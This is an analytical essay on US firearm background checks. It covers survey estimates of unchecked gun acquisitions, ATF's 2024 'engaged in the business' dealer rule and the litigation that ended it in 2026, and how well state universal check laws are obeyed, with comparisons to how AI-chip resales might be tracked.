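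They also pointed to older acquisitions in their own data, where 57 percent of people who had last got a gun more than five years before the survey reported no check. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those people got their guns before 1994, when there was no federal check. People who had acquired a gun recently were also more likely to have bought it from a shop, which would lower the share reporting no check even if private sellers behaved as before.

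Both sides of the gun debate accepted the new 22 percent figure and drew different but compatible conclusions from it. Cook told The Trace that it made a universal background check requirement "more attainable, and cheaper", since fewer transfers would have to change. Miller stressed that millions of people a year still got guns without a check. *40 Percent Myth Further Debunked by Suspiciously-timed Harvard Report* (2017), from the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, said the study should finally have ended use of the 40 percent "factoid".

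The new figure was soon misquoted too. A page from the gun-control group Everytown is headed *22 percent of Americans report acquiring their most recent gun without a background check*. The 22 percent is a share of owners who got a gun in the previous two years. Most American adults don't own a gun, and among all owners, 42 percent got their most recent gun without a background check.

### Who answers, and what they remember

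Self-reports probably understate the share of gun acquisitions made without a background check. Someone who skipped a legally required check has a reason to say otherwise, even in an online survey with no interviewer. People legally barred from having guns have even more reason to deny owning one. The survey also missed anyone who had bought a gun and already sold it, which would include many small traffickers. These groups matter a great deal for crime but may be too small to change the national figure much.

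Coverage is another weakness. Only about 14 percent of the people GfK approached had joined its panel, and about 55 percent of the members it invited completed the April survey. The combined response rate was therefore about 8 percent, far below even the lower response rate of the 1994 survey. Weighting can correct for differences in age or region, but not for any tendency of people who distrust surveys to also distrust background checks.

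Owners' mistakes can make the estimate too high or too low. Some buyers may not have noticed the dealer running a check, and others may remember filling in a form and assume that a check followed. The survey also had 148 owners who said they didn't know or had no opinion, though only 23 of them had got their gun recently. Miller, Hepburn and Azrael estimated the missing answers statistically from details such as where the owner got the gun. They put most weight on the two-year figures because people remember recent events better.

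Gifts and inheritances are hard to classify. If a father passes a check to buy a shotgun from a dealer and then gives it to his daughter, the survey counts her as a bypass because she wasn't checked herself. That is reasonable if the aim is to vet every holder or to know who has the gun now, since a police trace would stop at the father. But the 22 percent figure is misleading if read as the share of people who evaded the system, because an heir who receives a rifle her grandfather bought in 1960 usually wasn't required to pass a check.

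### Newer surveys, but no newer estimate

The same researchers have run further national surveys but have mostly reported on other questions. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households*, based on a 2019 survey, reports that 11 percent of gun owners wrongly believed their state did not require background checks for private sales, so some sellers who skip a required check may not know about the requirement. *Firearm Purchasing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Miller, Zhang and Azrael, 2021) uses a 2021 survey to estimate how many people had bought guns and who they were.

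The most recent survey, from December 2024, sampled 12,909 adults, of whom 4,059 owned a gun (Hemenway, Miller, Mason and colleagues, 2026, *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024*). That is two and a half times as many owners as in 2015, enough to narrow the intervals in the table considerably. But the six papers listed in the Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *A Half Dozen New HICRC Journal Articles Have Already Been Published in 2026* cover topics such as new owners, theft and mental health care, and the center mentions no overall bypass share among their findings.

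One of the six, *Privately made firearm in the US*, does have a figure for homemade guns. It reports that 67 percent of people who had acquired one in the previous two years underwent a check, with an interval from 49 to 82 percent. That figure comes from 40 people and can't be generalized to all guns. A separate 2026 survey with a similar name drew attention for its findings on gun ownership and self-defence. Charles (2026) covered it for the conservative site Townhall in *Anti-Gunners Won't Like the Findings of 2026 National Firearms Survey*.

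The 2015 estimate of 22 percent therefore remains the best national figure. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* still cites it to explain why the number of checks doesn't equal the number of sales. The estimate could easily be out of date. More states have required checks since the survey's 2013 cut-off, which should have lowered the share. But about three million Americans now own some ten million homemade guns, and the 2024 survey suggests that many got them without a check. It isn't clear which change has had the larger effect.

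### From a share to a yearly number

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Nearly 30 million acquire guns amid pandemic, including 11 million first-time owners* reports an estimate, based on the 2024 survey, that 29.8 million adults acquired guns between 2021 and 2024. If 22 percent of them did so without a background check, that is about 6.6 million people in four years, or 1.6 million a year. The 2015 interval of 16 to 27 percent gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 million a year.

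This estimate assumes the 2015 share still holds, and it applies a figure for the latest gun acquired in a two-year period to a four-year one. It also counts each person once, so someone who bought a gun privately every year from 2021 to 2024 counts as one transfer instead of four. The true number of transfers is therefore probably higher than 1.6 million. The interval reflects only sampling error in the 22 percent.

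Estimating the share of guns from the share of people requires another assumption. The Journalist's Resource cites ATF figures showing that almost 16 million guns entered circulation in 2013, nearly all of which would have reached their first owners through dealers. If 1.6 million guns changed hands in private, unchecked transfers in a similar year, they would be about 9 percent of the combined total. With two guns per transfer, the share would be about 17 percent. Counting used guns sold by dealers would raise the total and lower both percentages. So if 22 percent of people acquired guns without a check, the share of guns acquired that way could easily be 10 or 15 percent.

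In 2015, eight health organisations and the American Bar Association called for universal checks and estimated, by extrapolating from the 1994 survey, that 6.6 million guns were sold every year without a background check. That figure matches the four-year total above but covers a single year, and it is more than three times the two million a year that Cook and Ludwig had estimated from the same survey.

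### The same figure for GPUs

The choice of denominator would matter far more for GPUs, because ownership is so concentrated. Suppose one cloud company buys 100,000 GPUs from an authorised distributor, while 500 small firms each buy eight from brokers and nobody reports those sales. The bypass share would be 99.8 percent of transactions but under 4 percent of chips. A government worried about large training clusters would look at the share of chips, while one worried about a network of small smugglers might learn more from the share of transactions.

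To calculate either, a researcher would have to count every change of owner or holder over some period, including resales, leases and transfers between related companies, and then find out which went unreported. Nobody has to report sales inside the United States yet, so for those a researcher could only count the ones that a proposed rule would cover.

A survey like the 2015 one would be hard to carry out with owners of data-center GPUs. GfK could recruit adults at random because adults are easy to find, and a fairly large minority of them own guns. Few companies own data-center GPUs, and no public list identifies them. The largest have commercial reasons not to describe their stock to a pollster, and smugglers wouldn't answer.

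It might be easier to sample chips. Nvidia and AMD know what they sold and to whom, so an auditor with access to their records could pick 1,000 serial numbers at random, ask each first buyer where the chip is now, and follow the chain from there. The number of chips nobody could find would set an upper limit on diversion in the sample. But the companies' sales records are private, and BIS has no complete list. The closest available figure for diversion is Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, which covers only chips that went to China. Nobody has published a count of ordinary resales to compare it with.

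## Where an occasional seller becomes a dealer

How many gun sales fall outside the federal system depends partly on who needs a dealer's licence. Federal law requires one for anyone "engaged in the business" of dealing in firearms. That includes someone who runs a gun shop but not someone who sells a single inherited shotgun, and Congress has never set an exact line between them.

A dealer's licence costs $200 for the first three years and $90 for each three-year renewal, and applicants must send ATF a photograph and fingerprints. Anyone who willfully deals without a licence risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

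### From "livelihood and profit" to profit alone

The 1968 Act did not define the phrase. In 1979 ATF asked the public whether it should, and about 65 percent of the 844 replies were in favour, according to ATF (2024). One idea was to count anyone who sold more than a certain number of guns a year as a dealer, with suggested numbers ranging from "more than one" to "more than 100". ATF adopted none of them, because people could stay under the number, avoid the licence and keep no records, which would make their guns harder to trace.

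The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 defined a dealer by the seller's purpose. A dealer was someone who regularly put time and labour into trading guns and whose main aim was "livelihood and profit" from "repetitive" buying and reselling. Congress excluded people who make occasional sales for a hobby or to improve a collection, and people who sell all or part of a personal collection.

A committee report of the time explained that part-time dealers with another main income would need a licence if they sold guns mainly for profit. But a seller with a full-time job could still argue that guns weren't his livelihood. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of June 2022 removed that argument by requiring a licence for anyone who repeatedly buys and resells guns "to predominantly earn a profit", even if he earns his living some other way.

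Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule* (2026) traces the change partly to a 2019 shooting in Midland and Odessa, Texas, in which a gunman shot 32 people, killing seven. After failing a background check at a licensed dealer, he had bought a rifle from an unlicensed seller he found online. The case supports new wording less than it seems to, because a court sentenced the seller for unlicensed dealing in January 2021, while the 1986 definition was still in force. The old law was broad enough to punish him, but it had not led him to get a licence before he sold the rifle.

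Neither definition contains a number, so courts look at all the circumstances. In 2011 a federal appeals court listed the relevant factors as the quantity and frequency of sales, their location and conditions, the price and type of guns, and the seller's behaviour and intent. Very few sales can be enough. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026), the proposal to withdraw most of the 2024 rule, cites the case of a man who tried to sell one gun and told the buyer he could get more. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2013. The same document says that a person who sells 50 guns may not need a licence if he is selling off his own collection. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the seller knew he was breaking the law, so an honest mistake about whether a licence is needed is not a crime.

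### What the 2024 rule presumed

In April 2024, ATF published a rule that copied the new definition into its regulations and added a list of presumptions. These were patterns of conduct that would count as dealing unless the seller produced evidence to the contrary. Legis1, a political news service, summarises several of them from a Congressional Research Service report, and ATF's proposal gives the exact terms of the first two:

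- repeatedly reselling guns, or offering them for resale, within 30 days of buying them
- doing so within a year, if the guns were new or like new in their original packaging, or were of the same make and model
- spending more on guns than the seller's reported taxable income
- selling through sham businesses or straw purchasers, people who buy a gun for someone else while claiming it is for themselves

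ATF uses each pattern as evidence of a motive it can't observe. Someone who resells a pistol in its original box after two weeks probably never wanted to shoot it. Someone who spends $60,000 on guns and reports an income of $40,000 may well be buying new stock with the proceeds of earlier sales.

The rule separately listed seven circumstances that supported a presumption that the seller intended to make a profit, such as opening a business account to take card payments for guns. It presumed that people who gave guns as genuine gifts or sold inherited ones were not dealers. But its definition of a "personal collection" excluded guns bought mainly for self-protection, so someone selling several home-defence pistols could not rely on the collector's exemption.

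The presumptions applied in civil and administrative cases, such as a forfeiture of seized guns or a decision to refuse a licence. They did not apply in criminal trials, although ATF thought judges might use them when telling juries what they could infer.

The rule also covered dealers who lost or gave up their licences. ATF had found some of them moving shop stock into a "personal collection" and selling it without background checks, a practice gun-control groups call the fire-sale loophole. The rule gave a former dealer 30 days to dispose of his stock. After that he could make only occasional sales, and only to licensed dealers.

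### The 23,006 new dealers who did not appear

The Justice Department estimated that 23,006 unlicensed sellers would have to get licences, according to Legis1. That would have increased the number of ordinary gun dealers by almost half. ATF's proposal gives figures on applications for the standard dealer's licence (Type 01), and the yearly changes are calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | New applications | Change on previous year | Licensed dealers |
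|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7,445 | | 52,993 |
| 2022 | 5,619 | −25% | 52,173 |
| 2023 | 4,544 | −19% | 50,314 |
| 2024 | 4,350 | −4% | 47,776 |
| 2025 | 4,160 | −4% | 46,072 |

The rule took effect on May 20, 2024, about two-thirds of the way through fiscal 2024. Applications kept falling, but more slowly than before, so the rule may have brought in a few sellers. If applications had continued to fall by 19 percent a year after 2023, ATF would have received about 6,650 over the next two years instead of 8,510. Even if the rule accounted for the whole difference of about 1,860, that would be only 8 percent of the forecast. The decline may have been levelling off anyway.

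ATF concludes that the presumptions failed. Everytown replies that other factors could have hidden their effect. Some sellers may have stopped selling instead of applying for a license, and others may have expected Donald Trump to scrap the rule after he won the November 2024 election. Gun sales were also falling, which made it a bad time to open a gun business. The election can't explain why no effect appeared before November, but a court order might partly explain it. Three weeks after the rule took effect, a federal judge in Texas barred ATF from enforcing it against four states, including Texas, and several gun-rights groups.

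ATF partly accepts the suggestion that sellers stopped. Its proposal warns that people who gave up selling after 2024 might start again without a licence. If the rule drove unlicensed sellers out of the market, it did some of what its supporters wanted, even though those sellers never applied for licences. Nobody has counted the sellers who quit, so the application figures show that the forecast was wrong but not that the rule had no effect.

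ATF also asked its field offices whether anyone had cited the presumptions in a civil case, and found no examples. It had brought only two relevant proceedings since April 2024, both against people who already had licences, which makes them a poor test of a rule aimed at unlicensed people. Legis1 also cites an analysis by The Trace of more than 600 federal firearms prosecutions, which found no change in the types of charges brought. That is expected, since the presumptions didn't apply in criminal trials.

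### How the rule ended in 2026

The four states had sued alongside the gun-rights group Gun Owners of America and other plaintiffs. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk ruled for them in June 2024, and the Biden administration appealed. In July 2024, a Kansas court refused to block the rule. In September 2025, in a separate suit that included the NRA, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) held that ATF had exceeded its authority.

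By then the Trump administration was reviewing the rule. On April 16, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2026) asked the appeals court to dismiss the appeal in the Texas case because ATF would soon propose a replacement rule, and the court agreed. ATF published the proposal on May 6. It would delete the presumptions, the limits on former dealers' stock, and the definition of a personal collection that excluded guns for self-protection, but keep Congress's 2022 wording. ATF had received 2,231 comments when the comment period closed in early August.

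The Justice Department then asked Kacsmaryk to pause the case while ATF finished its work. The states and gun groups objected, arguing in *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Stay* (2026) that the rule had presumed them to be criminals for making lawful private sales. On June 12 Kacsmaryk refused the pause and struck down the whole rule. The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas forbids ATF to apply the rule to anyone, including people who had no part in the lawsuit. A group of other states wanted to defend the rule because the federal government no longer would, but Kacsmaryk turned them away.

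On July 10 the Justice Department asked the judge to leave parts of the rule standing. He refused on August 13, finding that ATF would never have issued the rule without the parts he had struck down, according to NRA-ILA's *Biden-Era “Engaged in the Business” Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026). He also criticised the new proposal for keeping language that would let ATF regulate gun owners who had never sold a gun. The Western Journal's *Judge Keeps Major Biden Admin Gun Rule On Ice* quotes him calling the department "too clever by half".

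ATF has since appealed, according to *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026), published on October 13 by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. In April, the same administration had abandoned its predecessor's appeal over the same rule. It probably appealed this time because ATF's proposal edits the text of the 2024 rule, and the department had complained in July that losing all of it would make the replacement harder to write.

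No final rule had appeared by November 16, 2026, when ATF's *Repeal* page still listed the change as a proposal. Until the appeal or the rulemaking ends, sellers have the text of the 2022 Act and decades of court decisions to go by. ATF maintains that repeal does not change the scope of the law, which is right in the narrow sense that unlicensed dealing is a crime by statute, whether or not the regulation exists.

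### Do presumptions help sellers or trap them?

Everytown mainly argues that the presumptions guide sellers. A seller who reads that reselling new pistols within 30 days counts as dealing can get a licence, or stop, before ATF takes action against him. On this view, few enforcement cases might even be a sign of success. Everytown also notes that ATF still uses presumptions elsewhere, such as in its plan for deciding which people barred from owning guns may regain their rights.

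ATF now considers the guidance unnecessary because the definition is "readily comprehensible". That is hard to reconcile with the proposal's footnotes, which list ATF advice on the subject going back to 1969, covering gun shows, flea markets, raffles, auctions and internet sales. ATF also accepts in the proposal that there is "no bright line" between personal sales and a business.

ATF's argument about the burden of proof is better. In a civil case, a presumption can require a seller either to produce some evidence or to persuade the court that he is innocent. ATF said in 2024 that its presumptions required only some evidence. It now argues that each pattern on the list would already let a court rule against a seller who offered no explanation, so the presumptions changed nothing. If they changed nothing, people could reasonably suspect that they were meant to do more. Kacsmaryk held that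 the presumptions required gun owners to "prove innocence". He also found that some conflicted with the statute, because they could treat a person as a dealer for being willing and able to buy and resell guns, while the statute refers to repetitive purchase and resale.

This is a good reason to drop the presumptions as rules of evidence, and Everytown offers to have them rewritten so that the burden clearly stays with the government. ATF could still publish the patterns as examples with no legal force, and it already concedes that a court may treat the same conduct as evidence of dealing.

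Gun-rights groups object above all to vagueness. AmmoLand's *Court Delivers Crushing Blow to ATF’s ‘Engaged in the Business’ Rule* (2026) asks how many sales count as "repetitive" and what counts as a profit, and argues that the uncertainty frightened law-abiding owners out of selling. The concern is fair, but most of the uncertainty comes from the statute. Congress put the word "repetitive" in the law in 1986, and removing the presumptions eliminates the only official time periods for applying it.

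The rule's presumptions about quick resale required repeated sales or offers, so AmmoLand overstates the rule when it claims that anyone who sold one gun was presumed to be a dealer. NRA-ILA is closer to right in objecting that a single sale, or even an offer, could be enough. But that was already possible before the rule, since the man convicted over one attempted sale lost his appeal 11 years earlier. ATF still holds that two sales can make someone a dealer if they intend to keep selling.

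Critics also saw the rule as a way to impose universal background checks without a vote in Congress, and NRA-ILA reports that ATF conceded this in its court filings. ATF's proposal describes the old rule as approaching such a system but denies that it could have created one. The rule would probably have fallen well short. Of the estimated 1.6 million people a year who get a gun without a check, fewer than half, perhaps 700,000, buy it. To cover those purchases, the 23,006 new dealers would have had to average more than 30 such sales a year each. If they had averaged ten, the rule would have extended checks to about a third of the purchases. That would still have been a big change for a regulation to make, which may be why both sides fought so hard over it.

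### Counting sales instead of judging motives

Setting a numerical limit would answer AmmoLand's question about how many sales are too many, and states already do this for cars. Texas lets people sell up to four vehicles of the same type in a calendar year without a dealer's licence, if the vehicles are registered in their own names. Florida presumes that anyone who buys, sells or deals in three or more vehicles within 12 months is in the business. This is also a presumption, but sellers can tell whether it applies to them by counting vehicles.

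A sales limit works for cars partly because the state issues a title for each vehicle and records each new owner, so an official can look up how many cars a person has sold. Cars sold by someone who stays under the limit also remain traceable. Most American guns have no title. If Congress set the limit at four guns a year, ATF would have no list showing who had sold a fifth, and every gun sold under the limit would go unrecorded. ATF's objection in 1979 was therefore stronger for guns than it would be for cars, and it applies equally to the 100-item limit in the CNAS draft for chips.

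Purpose tests have the opposite weakness. They can reach a trafficker after his second sale, but investigators have to prove his intent. A prosecutor who must show that a seller intended to profit and knew the conduct was illegal will tend to choose cases with dozens of guns and a trail of messages. Small sellers may be breaking the law with little risk that anyone will prove it.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on military exports, require companies that make or export defense articles to register and pay a fee. The same requirement applies to brokers, which broadly means people who help arrange a deal on someone else's behalf. Makers and exporters must register even if they make or export a defense article only once, so nobody has to decide how many deals make a business. Brokers must also send the department a yearly report of their activities.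 ATF notes in its proposal that these duties are separate from the dealer's licence.

Domestic gun law is more lenient with go-betweens than the State Department is, which registers middlemen because they can move weapons they never handle. ATF doesn't require a licence for an auctioneer who helps sell an estate's guns for a commission, as long as he doesn't buy the guns or take possession of them for sale.

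AI chips fall under the Commerce Department's rules, so people who arrange GPU sales do not have to register as arms brokers. They also do not need the equivalent of a gun dealer's licence.

### Three sellers on the line

A retired hunter who owns 60 guns could sell 25 of them over a year without a federal licence, even if he wanted the money and sold some for more than he paid, because Congress exempted people who sell all or part of a personal collection. He would lose that protection if he began restocking. In one case that ATF cites, a defendant claimed to be selling off his collection, but the court held that he was a dealer, noting how often he sold, his profit margins and secrecy, and his references to guns that were "brand new" or "coming in".

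A limit of four guns a year would make the hunter a dealer at his fifth sale. He would have to apply for a licence, keep records and accept inspections just to get out of his hobby. That seems unfair, and lawmakers could soften it by not counting guns he sold to a licensed dealer. But his reason for selling doesn't affect tracing. If he sells all 25 guns to private individuals and nobody keeps a record, a trace of any of them will stop at him or an earlier owner.

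Suppose a drug company replaces its computers and sells eight old servers, containing 64 H100s, to a single buyer. It bought the GPUs to use them, and it isn't going to buy more for resale. Under a test like the one for guns, it is not a dealer, whatever price it gets. Under a numerical limit, the answer would depend on whether officials count one sale, eight servers or 64 chips. The car laws count vehicles, and a similar rule that counted GPUs would make the company a dealer after this one sale.

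The third seller buys three used H100s a month and resells them within a few weeks. That is 36 a year, little more than half the number the drug company sold in one afternoon. A purpose test would make him a dealer almost from the start. His intent would be easier to prove than a gun seller's, because few people buy data-center GPUs to collect them or use them at home. The 30-day presumption would likely apply to him. Under a four-chip limit, he would need a licence in his second month.

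The table tests these sellers against four possible lines between an occasional seller and a dealer. The last column shows the result if arms-style registration were extended to GPUs and domestic gun sales, covering anyone who buys to resell or arranges sales for others. The CNAS column is based on the assumption that each GPU counts as one item, and it excludes sales between Americans inside the United States.

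| Seller | Purpose test | More than four items a year | CNAS limit of 100 items in three months | Registration from the first deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter selling 25 of his own guns | Exempt | Covered | Not about guns | Exempt |
| Company selling 64 GPUs once | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt, but an agent who arranged the sale would register |
| Individual reselling three GPUs a month | Covered | Covered from the second month | Exempt | Covered |

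A purpose test suits a licensing law because it leaves ordinary owners alone and puts the paperwork on people who trade for a living or a side income. It suits a law meant to track chips much less well. A smuggler could buy the drug company's servers, with their 64 GPUs, and the company would have no duty to report the sale, while the man who sells three GPUs a month would have to report his. Requiring registration from the first deal would help if the company used an agent, who could then be made to report the buyer's name. If the company found the buyer itself, the sale would be recorded only under a rule that counted chips or one that covered every owner.

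## Whether private sellers obey background check laws

Several states have universal background check laws, which cover every gun owner. Congress has not enacted a national version, though the House of Representatives passed one in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*. The state laws therefore offer the best evidence of what private sellers do once the legal gap is closed.

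### How a private sale works under such a law

A woman in Denver who wants to sell her pistol to a colleague must go through a licensed dealer, who handles the sale as if the pistol came from his own stock. The dealer requests a check from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI), and the seller may not hand over the pistol until CBI approves. The dealer usually charges a fee, and the state may add its own, which in Colorado was $10 a check in 2014, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Background Checks and Fees for Gun Transfers* (2014), an official estimate of what repealing the law would cost. Skipping the check was a misdemeanor that carried 6 to 18 months in jail, a fine of $500 to $5,000, or both.

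Laws like Colorado's usually exempt gifts between close relatives, inherited guns, and some temporary transfers, such as loans at a shooting range or on a hunting trip. Other states check buyers when they apply for a permit to buy a gun, and some, including Connecticut, check them both at the permit stage and at the sale, according to Everytown's *Which states require background checks and/or permits to purchase handguns?*.

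In *Background Checks for Firearms Sales and Loans*, Kopel (2016), a lawyer, argues that the exemptions in the model law Everytown promotes are too narrow. The model law requires people to go to a gun shop for most loans, and again to return the gun. Kopel argues that this makes criminals of people who teach gun safety or store a friend's guns. He takes no position on whether states should regulate private sales, but he thinks that requiring a dealer defeats the purpose by discouraging sellers from complying. He would let the buyer and seller run the check by telephone or online, and would exempt buyers who already hold a handgun carry permit. More sellers would probably comply under these rules, but police would have no record to trace unless somebody also kept a form.

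### Colorado's forecast and the count that followed

If private sellers obey a new background check law, the number of checks should rise. Colorado's legislative analysts forecast about 420,000 extra checks in the two years after the state's law took effect in July 2013. The Associated Press' *Colorado Gun Law Relies On Flawed Estimate* reported that the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) ran about 13,600 checks on private sales in the first year, or 7 percent of that year's forecast. The legislature had authorised roughly 26 new staff to handle the extra checks, and CBI left about 14 of the posts empty.

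Even the 13,600 figure overstates what the law added, because CBI included checks at gun shows, which Colorado had required since 2000. Associated Press (2014) reported that only 3,838 of the 6,198 private checks in the law's first six months came under the new requirement. If that proportion held for the whole year, the law added about 8,400 checks, out of 311,000 statewide.

The forecast was a poor benchmark, though, because the analysts had used the old claim that 40 percent of gun sales are private, which was the best figure they could find. The 2015 national survey points to a lower share. In that survey, 13 percent of all buyers and half of private buyers had no background check, so about 26 percent of buyers must have bought privately. Some of the private buyers who were checked had probably bought from licensed dealers at gun shows. If all of them had, the truly private share would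 be only 13 percent.

Those shares, combined with the roughly 297,000 other checks that CBI ran that year, imply between 45,000 and 105,000 private sales. The count of 13,600 is between an eighth and a third of that. The estimate is rough because it applies national shares from a small sample to one state and treats each check as one buyer. It suggests that the bad forecast explains at least half of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

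Rhonda Fields, the Democrat who sponsored the law, said the low count showed that people were complying. Gun-rights advocates said it proved the law was a needless burden.

### Comparing states before and after their laws

To measure the effect of a background check law, researchers need to estimate how many checks there would have been without it, because gun sales rise and fall for many other reasons. For example, the Colorado Bureau of Investigation ran a record 59,452 checks in July 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, just before a new state requirement for buyers began (Colorado Politics, *Colorado background checks surge ahead of new semiautomatic gun requirement*, 2026).

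The main study to attempt this, *Comprehensive background check policy and firearm background checks in three US states* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues, 2018), covered Delaware, Colorado and Washington. The researchers compared each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without such laws, chosen so that its rate of checks closely followed the state's own rate in the years before the law. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. They used monthly FBI figures from 1999 to 2016 and 29 comparison states. To estimate how large a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise for each comparison state as though it had also passed a law.

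*Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) adds Oregon and two more years of data from Washington, and covers only handguns.

| State | Law took effect | Change in checks, data to 2016 | Change in handgun checks, data to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | July 2013 | Up 22 to 34%, depending on gun type | Not studied |
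| Colorado | July 2013 | None detected | Not studied |
| Washington | December 2014 | None detected | Up 4% (p = 0.32) |
| Oregon | August 2015 | Not studied | Up 18% (p = 0.07) |

The p-values here are the share of comparison states that deviated from their predicted paths more than the state with the law did. That share was 2 of 27 for Oregon and 9 of 28 for Washington. Oregon's rise is probably real, but it does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

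Delaware's increase in background checks began about ten months after its law took effect, and it is larger than compliance alone would easily produce. The 2018 study estimated that full compliance would raise the number of checks by about 27 percent, but its calculation counted all private transfers, including the gifts and inheritances that these laws often exempt. Among people who bought their guns, 13 percent had no check in 2015, and checking all of them would have raised the number by only about 15 percent. Either private sales are unusually common in Delaware or something else also contributed to the increase. The researchers searched local news and repeatedly asked state agencies how Delaware had carried out its law, but learned nothing.

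Private sellers may have obeyed the laws even where studies detected no increase in checks. The 2018 study could not detect an increase of less than 5 percent, and private sales have made up only about 5 percent of Colorado's handgun checks since the law, so thousands of sellers could have obeyed without the study detecting it. In a cross-check with a different statistical method, handgun checks in Washington appeared to fall by 16 percent, which is hard to blame on a law that requires more of them. The method was picking up some other change in gun buying.

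The few direct counts of checks on private sales show some change. In Washington, their share of all handgun checks grew from 1.3 percent in the law's first year to 4.8 percent in 2018. In Colorado, private-sale checks away from gun shows increased while those at gun shows fell. But neither state has figures from long enough before its law to show how much of the change the law caused.

### What gun buyers report

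Surveys suggest higher compliance among private sellers than Colorado's count does. In the 2015 survey, only 26 percent of private buyers in states that regulated private sales had not had a background check, though that figure is based on very few people.

The higher unchecked share in states without these laws also doesn't measure the laws' effect, because states that pass gun laws differ from those that don't. Sellers in the regulated states may have been more willing to use a dealer before any law required it. Several of those states require a buyer's permit, so a private buyer there may have been counted as checked because he showed it to the seller. Colorado, Delaware and Washington adopted their laws without a permit requirement. The 26 percent figure comes from so few people that the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 47 percent.

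*A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent national survey, from 2019, in which 22 percent of gun owners got their latest gun without a check, even in states that require one. This figure is not comparable with the 26 percent, which covers only private purchases. The 22 percent covers gun owners in general, so it could include inherited guns and guns bought before the law took effect.

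### Why so few sellers turned up

Low counts of background checks on private sales could mean that there were few such sales, that sellers didn't know about the law, that they refused to follow it, or that sheriffs and dealers wouldn't take part. The evidence would look somewhat different in each case.

There could be few checks even if every seller obeyed the law, because few private sales took place. Settling this would require a count of private sales from before the law, and no state has one. The Colorado arithmetic above makes this an unlikely explanation on its own, but its margin of error is wide.

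Ignorance of the law is better documented. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households* found that 60 percent of gun owners in states with a private-sale law knew about it, 29 percent were unsure, and the rest thought there was no such law. The 60 percent overstates how many knew, because 45 percent of gun owners in states without the law also believed they had one, so many of the correct answers must have been guesses. If ignorance were the main problem, checks should increase gradually as word spreads, as they did in Washington. A late start like Delaware's would also fit.

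Some sellers certainly refused. Some gun shows encouraged people to ignore the law, and gun owners in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capital, where they passed guns to one another without checks. The rally doesn't establish how many sellers refused. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues point out that such events might have drawn sellers who would otherwise have used a dealer, but they had no way to measure this. NRA-ILA (2017) treated the study as confirmation that universal background check laws don't lead to universal checks. That is fair for Colorado and Washington, but it leaves out Delaware and assumes that the missing checks were for sales made in defiance of the law.

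Many county law enforcement officials in Colorado reportedly said they would not enforce the law, and some dealers declined to run checks for private parties. In Washington, police agencies said they would make no arrests at the rally or at a gun show where people planned to break the law. Colorado prosecutors had filed one case over a skipped private-sale check by the time of the 2014 estimate. Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025) found that courts convicted and sentenced nobody under the older gun-show requirement in the three fiscal years to 2024.

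A lack of prosecutions is weak evidence by itself, because it could mean either that everyone obeyed the law or that nobody looked for violations. Comparing counties would be more useful. If checks were scarce only where sheriffs or dealers had refused to cooperate, the problem would be their refusal rather than the sellers. A survey could separate ignorance from refusal by asking people who had sold a gun privately whether they ran a check and whether they knew the law required one. Surveys so far have asked buyers about checks and gun owners in general about the law.

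Private sellers in Nevada had no real way to comply with the universal background check measure that voters approved in November 2016. It required dealers to send private-sale checks to the FBI, although a state agency handled the checks on dealers' own sales. The FBI declined to do them, and the state's attorney general concluded that the law could not be enforced. A low number of private checks in 2017 is therefore not evidence that sellers were defying the law. The legislature passed a workable version in 2019.

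### Can police enforce the law without knowing who owns each gun?

Opponents often argue that universal checks are unenforceable without a register of guns and their owners. Suppose police in Colorado found a pistol on a man in 2015, and a dealer's form showed that his neighbour had bought it in 2010. The neighbour says he sold it in 2012, before checks were required. The man has no reason to contradict him, because reporting an illegal sale would get the neighbour into trouble and probably lead to hard questions for himself. There is no record of who had the pistol when the law took effect, so a prosecutor cannot prove that the sale came later.

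Someone who fears a register will conclude from this argument that the law is either useless or a first step toward a register, while someone who wants fewer unchecked sales may accept the same premise and ask for better records. Charbonneau and colleagues claim only that checks on private transfers are probably harder to enforce where buyers don't need a permit.

The argument is strongest for guns that people already owned when the law began, and it weakens over time. If the form in the example dated from 2014, the neighbour could not claim to have sold the pistol before July 2013. Nationally, the median traced gun turns up about three and a half years after its last known purchase. If a state follows the same pattern, then about three and a half years after its law began, roughly half the guns its police trace would have been sold new under the law. The neighbour could still claim that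 somebody stole the pistol, but that is harder to claim afterwards in states that require owners to report thefts.

A private seller accused of skipping the background check could also claim that he went to a dealer. Police can currently test that claim by looking for the form. ATF has proposed letting dealers discard most private-sale forms after 90 days. After that, a seller who obeyed the law might be unable to prove it, and a false claim would be harder to disprove, which would strengthen the critics' case.

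Police can build some cases without knowing a gun's history. An officer can answer an advertisement, pose as a buyer and see whether the seller asks for a check. At the Washington rally, people swapped guns in public and the police had said in advance that they would not arrest anyone, so a register would have made no difference there.

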